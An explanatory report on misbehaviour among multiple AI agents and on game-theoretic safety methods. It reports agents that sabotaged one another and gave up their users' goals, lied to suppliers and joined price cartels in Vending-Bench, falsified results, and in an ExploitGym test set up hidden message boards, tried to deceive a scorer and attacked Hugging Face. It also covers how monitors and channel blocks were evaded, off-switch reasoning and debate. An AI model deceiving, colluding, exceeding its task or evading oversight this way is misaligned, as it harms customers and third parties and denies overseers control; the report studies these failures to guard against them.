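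In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had proposed a measurable criterion that it expected to favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it described the proposal as both self-serving and principled, and reminded itself not to look as if it were choosing a metric to suit itself. The other two agents accepted the result and handed the project over to the winner.

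The contest ended the fight because the agents bound themselves to a rule and kept to it. But the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for, under an agreement those users had never approved. The choice of criterion also largely decided the winner, much as a false claim about an outside option can decide how two negotiators split a gain. The proposal would have sounded fair to someone who read only the messages between the agents.

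The agents didn't know about each other at first, so the early sabotage may have come from misunderstanding, real conflict or both. Telling them about the contradictory orders at the start would help separate the two. All three agents also ran on the same model, so an agent inclined to make peace always had partners with the same inclination. The 98 per cent truce rate among copies of Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against a model that locks it out and never relents. The experiment also used only one scenario, in which the three orders could not all succeed, so it can't show how often agents meet such conflicts in ordinary work.

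An operator could have prevented most of the damage with ordinary access controls. Translating a program did not require the power to disable another agent's account. A rule that only one agent at a time may replace the running program, with a person deciding between competing requests, would have ended the dispute before it escalated.

### Resisting exploitation in Vending-Bench Arena

Developers can't simply train their agents to yield, because an agent that always yields in chicken scores only 1 against any opponent that has noticed this. But training an agent to stand up to hostile opponents may make it hostile too. The main evidence for this comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location.

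Anderson writes that Claude began to lie, threaten rivals, form illegal cartels and refuse to pay refunds in the Arena when Anthropic introduced training to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic's account in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card is narrower. Anthropic says it found that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, so it removed that training for Opus 4.8. The passage concerns Vending-Bench 2, in which a single model runs the business, and doesn't mention cartels or threats.

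Without the training, Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct in Vending-Bench, but it earned less, partly because it fell for scams more easily and got worse deals from other agents. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports that the new model did not deceive or seek power, though it still took part in some price cartels.

This comparison doesn't isolate which training caused the problem. Anthropic removed the business training and the robustness training together, and the two models may differ in other ways. Andon Labs had also seen deceptive behaviour in the earlier Opus 4.6. If either kind of training did cause the deception, the simplest explanation is that it rewarded results. When an agent earns more by inventing a rival's quote, rewarding profit trains it to invent quotes, whether or not the opponent is hostile.

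In *Claude Opus 4.8 the System Card*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the fix. He argues that a model has to understand dishonest tactics well enough to defend itself without using them, and that leaving it naive can't be a lasting solution. He also suspects that removing the training made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. He cites an increase from 0.07 to 0.26 per cent on one measure of successful attacks. Anthropic did not draw this connection in the passage about Vending-Bench.

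The problem doesn't seem to have stayed fixed in later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned with Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier about a lower quote that didn't exist. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record for earnings while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

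The broken truces are also relevant to the incompatible-tasks experiment, where Anthropic counted a truce once all the agents had agreed to it. Agents competing for profit over a simulated year have more time and more reason to break an agreement.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of its behaviour, and reports large gains in resistance to prompt injection. The card's table of contents lists no Vending-Bench test. The audit and Vending-Bench Arena test different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The Arena is more relevant to a buyer who wants an agent to negotiate with competitors.

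Even so, these results don't prove that an agent has to be dishonest to compete. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices and refunding customers, although it too joined price cartels. An agent can also resist a scam without lying, by checking a claim or walking away.

Training could reward these responses and penalise false statements, even profitable ones. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model's conduct ethical. Anderson warns that adding a second model to catch bad behaviour won't be enough, because as long as lying raises the reward, training will favour lies that the second model misses. He also worries that an agent trained to resist manipulation may become more fixed on its current goal and harder for people to correct.

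The Arena's instructions may account for some of the aggression. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the company's tests, the agents in the trial of Claude Mythos Preview were told that only the most profitable would continue after a year and the others would face shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that Vending-Bench is obviously a test, and that a model might treat lying to a simulated supplier like lying to an opponent in Diplomacy. Running the same models without the threat of shutdown and with an instruction to make an honest profit would show how much of the misconduct depends on the prompt.

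## Collusion between agents that should act independently

In Vending-Bench Arena, sellers that might have competed for customers formed price cartels instead, which benefited the sellers at the customers' expense. Collusion like this can happen without any mistake, lie or threat among the group's members, because the harm falls on people outside the group. Economists have worked out the conditions for collusion most fully for sellers who set prices.

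### Why competing sellers can keep prices high

In Bertrand competition, sellers of the same product each set a price, and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose two shops pay $10 for a product that 100 customers a day will buy for up to $20. If both charge $20, they share the customers and earn $500 each. A shop that charges $19.99 gets all 100 customers and earns $999. The other shop then does better by charging even less, and both have a reason to keep undercutting until the price is at cost or a cent above it, so two sellers are enough to remove nearly all the profit.

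This changes if the shops compete every day. Suppose every seller charges $20 until somebody undercuts, and from then on they all charge $10. Write π for the sellers' combined profit per round at the high price, *n* for the number of sellers, and δ for the discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar expected in the next round. A seller that keeps charging the high price earns π/*n* in every round, which is worth

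(π/*n*) × 1/(1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts by a cent earns almost π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is therefore at least as good if

(π/*n*) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The discount factor must be at least 0.5 with two sellers, 0.67 with three and 0.875 with eight. The minimum rises because each extra seller reduces everyone's share of the profit, while the reward for undercutting stays the same. The threat of a price war is believable because once the others charge $10, no seller gains by charging anything else.

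A temporary price war can be enough to deter undercutting. With a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds of pricing at cost are enough when there are two sellers, and 15 rounds are enough when there are eight.

Real firms easily meet these conditions. At 5 per cent interest a year and with daily prices, δ is above 0.9998, which would support a cartel of more than 7,000 sellers. So impatience rarely prevents collusion. Sellers also have to settle on a price, notice when somebody cheats and cope with newcomers, and in many countries agreeing on prices is illegal. Charging $10 every day is also an equilibrium, so the formula shows only when high prices are possible. And if everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can punish undercutting in that round, so in theory sellers will undercut each other then and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round.

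### Learned strategy or failed learning?

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs can reach high prices without being told to cooperate. Their programs used Q-learning, which estimates how much each action will earn in each situation and updates the estimate after every round. Given enough time to learn, the programs responded to a rival's low price with low prices of their own, then gradually raised them again, much as in a temporary price war.

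One objection is that high prices may only show that the programs haven't finished learning. Suppose two programs can each charge $20 or $18 in the example above, and each happened to try $18 only in rounds when the other did too. Each has recorded a profit of $400 at $18 and $500 at $20, so both settle on $20 and stop experimenting. Either could now earn $800 by charging $18 while the other stays at $20, but neither has tried this. Neither has learned to punish price cuts, so a cleverer seller could undercut them without starting a price war.

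Customers pay $20 whether the programs have learned badly or are deterring each other from cutting prices. Better programs should bring prices down in the first case but may keep them up more reliably in the second. An experimenter can check for deterrence by forcing one program to cut its price. A rival that punishes the cut will lower its own price in response and later return to the old one.

The punishment pattern that Calvano and colleagues found is evidence that their programs' behavior was not simply a learning mistake. But *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites other research showing that competitors could easily exploit such programs, which also need long and costly training. These findings are compatible because a pricing program, like the Go programs, may respond well to the partner it trained with and badly to an unfamiliar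 opponent.

### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they would also keep prices high. Each seller in a repeated Bertrand market used a separate model to set its prices. The model was given every seller's past prices and the demand for its own seller's product, but not how demand depended on price. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit, and did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the competitor was a computer. The models could not exchange messages.

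Pairs of models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that lowering the price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopolist. A regulator reading either version would have no obvious reason to object to it.

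To find out why the models avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues restarted some runs from an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about price wars helped keep prices up, and it makes failed learning a less likely explanation than it was for Q-learning. The models also tended to follow a competitor's low price with low prices for several rounds, which is consistent with punishment. However, models that merely tracked each other's prices might produce a similar pattern.

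The results held when the sellers used different pricing agents, when demand differed between them, and in auctions. In the August 2026 version of the study, they also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Fish and colleagues also discuss a 2024 survey of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu. Managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills overestimated how much they would gain by undercutting. So there is little reason to expect more capable pricing agents to compete harder.

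Sellers can also collude without charging the same price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied markets with several products, in which sellers choose how much to supply and the price falls as the total supply rises. The models divided the products between them. Suppose there are two sellers and two products, supply costs nothing, and the price of each product is 12 minus the number of units on sale. If both sellers compete in both products, each supplies four units of each, the price is 4, and each seller earns 32. If each supplies only one product, it sells six units at a price of 6 and earns 36. Customers then pay 50% more per unit, and a check for matching prices would miss the collusion because the two firms sell different products.

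Anthropic tested larger groups in August 2026. Between three and eight agents sold a product in a Bertrand market, where they all paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

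The agreement was cheap talk, since nothing bound the agents to it. But in theory sellers could settle on many different prices or compete openly, and talking lets them coordinate on one of these outcomes. Coordinating should be much harder for eight sellers who can't talk.

Even after Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs also charge the same price when they compete fiercely. The test is whether the price is above cost, but Anthropic doesn't give the prices, the number of runs or the models used. If the agents were copies of one model, they may also have found a common price more easily than real competitors would, because copies tend to reason alike.

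### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of collusion outside a simulated market took place in July 2026, during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. The test gives an agent software with a known flaw and checks whether the agent can exploit it to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another, and about 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

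Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from the agents' messages and around 1,300 transcripts of their work. OpenAI published its own technical report. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with each other. While looking for another way to pass, some agents noticed that a shared service for downloading software let them leave notes for others. On the evening of 8 July, one agent used it to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand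 messages, and by 13 July the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret strings without exploiting the flaw. But they had read a paper about the test and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

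The group became fairly well organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed its work on to other agents. Agents named an owner for shared jobs, asked others to hold off and let one another veto plans. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, as loyal generals do in the Byzantine generals problem, but at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

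Many of these agents helped the group just before their own runs ended, which makes them different from a cartel in the economist's sense. Each seller in a cartel cooperates because it expects to profit later, so it should undercut the rest in its last round. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their task, so that others could learn from the outcome. Many of them sacrificed little, because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent that still hoped to pass cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

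The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and their ethical doubts rarely held them back. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a compromised account, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, because there was too much material for three people to read in six days. They caught it making errors and judging the agents too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. This is a serious weakness for the findings about motives, which depend heavily on the model's judgement, but it has little effect on the message counts.

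### Why the agents cooperated

The simplest explanation is that the agents were all trying to get a passing score and faced the same obstacle. Wijk and colleagues had the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour classified by apparent motive. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Shared reward-seeking also explains why impossible tasks dominated the discussion, but not why agents gave up their own chances in order to help others.

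Training to work in teams may explain that. OpenAI trains its models to split large tasks among subagents, which exchange messages through an official tool. It believes the habit of collaborating then spread to situations where the tool was switched off. In one relevant training run, unauthorised communication stayed about as common as before, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI also says that the research model trained during a period when agents had already built an earlier message board by accident, so such agents may have been repeating something they had practised.

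Anderson writes that, in OpenAI's view, subagent training played an important role in making agents defer to other agents. Some of the agents' reasoning fits this. For example, one agent that was reluctant to risk its own run wrote that "We should obey collective". But only 25 of the 100 joiners cited a direct assignment or a division of labour, so most don't seem to have joined because another agent told them to. A disposition to share and help would explain more of the behaviour than obedience.

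Agents may also have copied their peers. One recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". Participation rose from about 20 per cent of agents on the board to over 90 per cent after one agent showed that a method of attack worked. Imitation could explain the rise, but the demonstration also gave every agent a better reason to expect the attack to succeed. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have attracted agents inclined to misbehave more than it corrupted others.

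In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided this selection problem by deciding in advance which agents would work together. In a simulated investment firm, seven older open models received confidential news of a merger and could trade on it illegally. They made the illegal trade in 35.4 per cent of runs when working alone and in 68.2 per cent when three agents shared the job. In 62.2 per cent of runs, teams hid the reason for the trade from a manager and kept hiding it when she asked directly. Single agents did this in 31.0 per cent of runs.

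This suggests that working in a group can increase misconduct even when every agent starts out the same. But the teams also had different jobs from the single agent. One member's role was to collect and pass on both public and private market signals, which may have made the confidential news seem like a normal part of the work. A single agent that performed the same three roles in turn would be a fairer comparison.

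Shared reward-seeking has the strongest evidence as the reason the agents looked for help. A learned habit of collaborating probably explains why they answered one another so readily. Imitation's role is the least certain, because the evidence for it is mostly what agents wrote in their reasoning, and a stated reason isn't always the cause of an action. Researchers could test it with the method Fish and colleagues used on prices. They could rewind a run to the moment an agent found the board, insert or remove the thought that its peers were taking part, and see whether the agent joined.

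Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's have cooperated without permission. Anderson reports that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Cutting channels

The obvious remedy is to stop the agents communicating, but OpenAI found this difficult. Blocking communication would have made the Hugging Face attack much harder, because agents built on one another's discoveries. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared software service. This erased an earlier message board, although the people in charge of the response didn't know how significant the board was. Two days later, agents had found another way to leave messages on the new service.

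Agents may be able to collude through anything that one can change and another can read, such as a file name or a price. They could also hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. To limit these channels in a test, a developer can give each agent its own copy of every service it uses. Prices in a market are harder to hide, because sellers have to show them to customers, and rivals can usually see them too.

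### Mixing models

If agents collude because they are copies that think alike, using different models should help, but the evidence that it does is weak. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the sellers used different pricing agents. In the OpenAI test, both models joined the same attack, though the same company had trained them.

A monitor is more useful when it is built on a different model from the agents it watches, because a monitor built on the same model may find the same arguments persuasive, or even side with the agents. Anderson recommends using monitors from a different family of models. The same concern arises when one model judges or debates another as a safety check.

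### Changing the market

Market rules can make collusion less profitable whatever the agents intend. The discount condition shows where such rules have most effect. Suppose rivals need *k* rounds to respond to a price cut. The undercutting seller then earns the full profit π for *k* rounds instead of one, and the condition becomes

δ^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance each day that something else, such as a newcomer with lower prices, ends the arrangement. Even if the sellers ignore interest, δ is then 0.98. Up to 50 sellers can sustain the arrangement if they respond to a price cut the next day, but only five can if they take ten days. Quoting prices privately to each customer could cause such a delay. It would also make it harder for customers to compare prices, so they could lose some of the savings.

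Slowing the market down achieves less. If buyers placed one order a year instead of one a day, 5 per cent interest would lower the discount factor to about 0.95, and a cartel of 21 sellers could still hold together. Encouraging new sellers seems more promising, especially those whose agents have a reason to win customers quickly. But a newcomer that uses a similar pricing agent may join the cartel.

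### Auditing results

An auditor can look at what the agents achieve instead of what they say. In the example of the two shops, a price of $18 is 80 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, whether the agents agreed on it, drifted into it or learned badly. The auditor doesn't have to prove intent, and the check works even when the instructions look harmless. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, quoted by Fish and colleagues, said that "The model did it" is not compliance. Firms could run the same check in a simulated market before using a pricing agent.

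An auditor checking prices for collusion needs to know the sellers' costs, which are hard to establish in a real market, though a simulation's designer can simply set them. High prices can also have innocent causes, such as a shortage. When sellers divide up products or regions, the auditor has to estimate what prices would have been if they had competed.

For agents that do other kinds of work, the records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, apparently all in small experiments. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Either way, auditors need records that the agents can't alter.

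Someone also has to act on what an audit finds. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the Hugging Face attack began, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to agents that were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI now has systems that monitor agents' reasoning and can page staff at any hour. It says these systems would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

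Training can make agents less likely to collude. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on examples of honesty unrelated to trading, and the share of runs in which teams traded illegally fell from 68 to 37 per cent. Using a small honest model to guide a larger one worked better still. In the most stressful scenario, with instructions to behave ethically, it reduced persistent deception by teams from 80 to 3 per cent. But honesty alone wouldn't stop sellers from matching a public price, because they can do that without deceiving anyone.

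### The same disposition in a team and in a market

Developers want agents to share what they know, keep their promises and put the group's result ahead of their own. The teams that Paliskara and colleagues studied did badly partly because no agent would drop its own job for a more valuable one. The agents on the message board cooperated much better. They assigned owners, respected most requests to wait and handed over their notes before they finished, which would look like excellent teamwork in a company's own software project.

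Collusion and desirable cooperation have the same mathematical structure. Two sellers who both charge $20 are in the same position as Alice and Bob when both stay silent, so an agent that learns to sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma has also learned to sustain a cartel. The difference is the effect on customers, which the sellers' payoffs don't include.

An agent therefore needs to know who else its cooperation affects and whether its owner has allowed that cooperation. One workable rule is to cooperate freely through channels the operator has provided and to treat all other messages as coming from strangers. OpenAI plans to train its models to resist influence through unverified channels. In a market, the rule must also cover what agents coordinate on. Two shops with the same owner may set their prices together, but two competitors may not, even if both pairs use the same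 public list.

A rule against all unapproved cooperation would go too far. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible orders, the best outcomes came from agents that made peace with unfamiliar agents and called in a person, though nobody had authorised them to negotiate. In the OpenAI test, a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents tried.

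## Safety methods designed as games

Some safety methods set up a new game, whereas the remedies for misreporting and collusion mostly change the rules of an existing market or team. Designers choose the players and payoffs so that even a hostile or unreliable player can do little harm. Airport police have used security games, one of these methods, since 2007. The off-switch game and debate are proposals for keeping AI systems under human control.

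### Security games

A security game has a defender with too few guards and an attacker who can watch them before choosing a target. The defender commits to a patrol strategy, and the attacker then plays a best response. This order of moves makes it a Stackelberg game. The defender's main protection is randomness. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) explains that an attacker who studies a patrol can work out how often guards visit a target, but can't be sure whether they will be there at a particular hour.

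Suppose one guard protects two targets worth 6 and 3 to the attacker, who gains nothing by attacking a target while the guard is there. If the guard always stays at the first target, the attacker takes the second and gains 3. If the guard is at the first target with probability *p*, the attacker expects

6(1 − *p*) from the first target, and 3*p* from the second

These are equal when *p* is 2/3, and the attacker then gains 2 on average from attacking either target. Guarding the first target any less would raise the attacker's average gain there above 2, and guarding it any more would do the same at the second.

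If the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, this is the minimax strategy. When the two sides value targets differently, as they often do, the defender can benefit from committing first. Suppose the defender would lose 10 from a successful attack on the first target and 2 from one on the second. If the defender guards the first target slightly more than two-thirds of the time, the attacker chooses the second, and the defender loses about 1.33 on average. If the attacker could not observe the patrol before choosing, the defender would lose 1.67 in equilibrium.

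Los Angeles International Airport adopted a system of this kind, called ARMOR, in 2007. It randomises checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), its developers consulted airport safety experts to set the payoffs, which were tied to the number of people an attack might kill. The developers believe ARMOR was the first use of game theory for day-to-day security recommendations. Later systems have scheduled US air marshals and Coast Guard patrols.

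Attacks are so rare that nobody could measure whether ARMOR prevented any. Airport police seized significantly more firearms and drugs after they began using it. This is weak evidence about ARMOR's effect on terrorism, because smugglers may not study patrols the way attackers in the model do, and other things at the airport may have changed.

Real attackers also make mistakes, and a defender can take advantage of them. In the zero-sum example, always guarding the first target reduces the average loss from 2 to 1.5 against an attacker who ignores the patrol and picks a target at random. But an attacker who watched the patrol would then gain 3, so a model of the attacker's mistakes helps only if it fits the actual attacker. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that defenders did better in experiments when their models allowed for attackers who were not fully rational.

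### The off-switch game

An agent with a goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it's off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent would do better to leave the switch alone.

The players are a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the person, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which also gives a payoff of 0. The robot's payoff is always the same as the person's.

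Write π(*U*) for the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and E for an average over the robot's beliefs. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose an agent can delete some files. It assigns a 75 per cent chance that the files are useless and deleting them is worth 4, and a 25 per cent chance that the owner needs them and deleting them is worth −8. If it acts at once, its expected payoff is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1. If it waits for the owner to decide, and the owner always chooses correctly, the files are deleted only when that is worth 4, so its expected payoff is 0.75 × 4 = 3. Waiting gains it 2, which is the expected harm that the owner prevents.

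Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 3(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 3 − 5*e*, so the agent should wait only if the owner errs less than 40 per cent of the time. The table shows how this limit changes with the agent's confidence.

| Agent's confidence that deleting is right | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect owner | Owner's error rate above which the agent won't wait |
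|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2 | 2 | 33% |
| 75% | 1 | 3 | 40% |
| 95% | 3.4 | 3.8 | 10% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0% |

At 50 per cent, the agent's alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. At 100 per cent, any chance of a mistaken shutdown makes waiting worse than acting, so the agent would disable the switch.

If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting becomes

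Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to approve as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the person's judgement, and the second is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and argues that the bell curve and the original model of human error are usually unrealistic.

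Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the real uncertainty, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the agent doubt everything. An agent with too much doubt does little useful work, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their model. If the agent could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

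The weakest assumption is that the agent wants whatever the person wants. An agent that values something else would have no reason to treat shutdown as useful advice. Nobody can yet give a language model a chosen goal and degree of doubt, so the game describes the agent a designer should aim for but doesn't explain how to build one.

### Two agents and an adversary

With several agents, the value of asking a person can also depend on what the other agents do. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies a game in which each of two agents can take one of two actions or ask a person to choose between them. The person chooses the better action with probability *p*. The researchers call the system corrigible, meaning open to correction, if its only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to ask.

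When each agent's best action is the same whatever the other does, a more reliable supervisor makes both agents more willing to consult the supervisor. But when the agents think their interests may conflict, an agent sometimes becomes more willing to consult the supervisor as the supervisor becomes less reliable. Designers therefore can't assume that a group of agents will consult a better supervisor more. A group can also resist correction even when each member would accept it on its own.

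In a second version, only one agent has to accept oversight. It defends a computer network against an adversary, and the person it can ask has seen the adversary's move. Suppose the defender can protect only one of two servers, scores 4 if it picks the one under attack and 0 otherwise, and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the attack is on the mail server. Its expected score is 2.8 if it protects that server and 4*p* if it asks, where *p* is the probability that the person is right, so it should ask if *p* is above 0.7. Dable-Heath and colleagues prove more generally that the defender will ask a perfectly reliable person whenever it is uncertain which action is better, and that it never gains by asking a person who chooses at random.

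This version assumes that the adversary doesn't know a person is advising the defender. A real attacker might find out and feed the person false information, or trigger so many alarms that the person stops reading them. Dable-Heath and colleagues also point out that an agent is no longer autonomous if it asks the person before every action.

### Debate

A person can correct an agent only if the person can tell good actions from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate for questions too hard for the person to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Their payoffs are zero-sum, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

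Suppose one debater claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to a certain total, and the judge has time to look up only one number. The other debater disputes the total. The first debater must then give a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that these add up to the original total. If the original total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too, and the second debater disputes that one. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge looks up.

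In complexity theory, a judge working alone with limited time can settle questions that have a short, checkable proof, a class called NP. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, a class computer scientists believe is much larger. In a small experiment, they also had debaters reveal pixels of handwritten digits to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

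### Arguments with flaws nobody can find

Real debaters, unlike perfect ones, can't find every mistake. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes work from 2020 by Barnes and Christiano, who found that a debater defending a wrong answer could build an argument so long and complicated that the other debater had no simple reply. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

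*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether a very large number is prime, but if it isn't, finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest debater says that a number of this kind is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these ten claims is false but not which. If only one is false, the opponent has a one in ten chance of guessing it, and the chance of guessing correctly through three rounds of splitting is one in a thousand.

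One solution, called doubly-efficient debate, gives the honest side a strategy it can compute in a reasonable time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that this strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument, which removes much of the saving expected from splitting it up.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but changes the opponent's job. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can call each smaller claim 90 per cent likely and still be certain that one of them is false, so it can consistently reject the conclusion. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90 per cent is too low, it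 gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, for an average of

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The dishonest prover gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator that can limit the prover's winnings in this way without using much more computation than the prover.

This makes the honest prover's job harder, because a correct argument can look just as fragile as a false one. The method therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, ρ is 10 for a conclusion that needs all ten of its supporting claims, and 4 for one that needs only a majority of studies when two-thirds of them support it. The first version of the proof defined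 stability incorrectly, and the researchers corrected the definition in a later revision.

With *d* levels of splitting, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(*d*+1). For three levels, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4, and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The estimator must be accurate enough to detect such small payoffs, and the computation in the proof grows with the square of the required accuracy. Raising ρ from 4 to 10 would multiply that computation by about 1,500. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence much better than long chains in which every step matters. When an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the method rejects them, which loses a correct answer but doesn't accept a false one.

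### What happens when models debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems. The model wrote solutions in one role, called Alice, and criticised them in another, called Bob. A weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share.

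Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions included text that impersonated another participant, such as the judge. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while her reward kept rising. With Bob, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed close to it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without Bob. The steady accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know to stop training at the peak.

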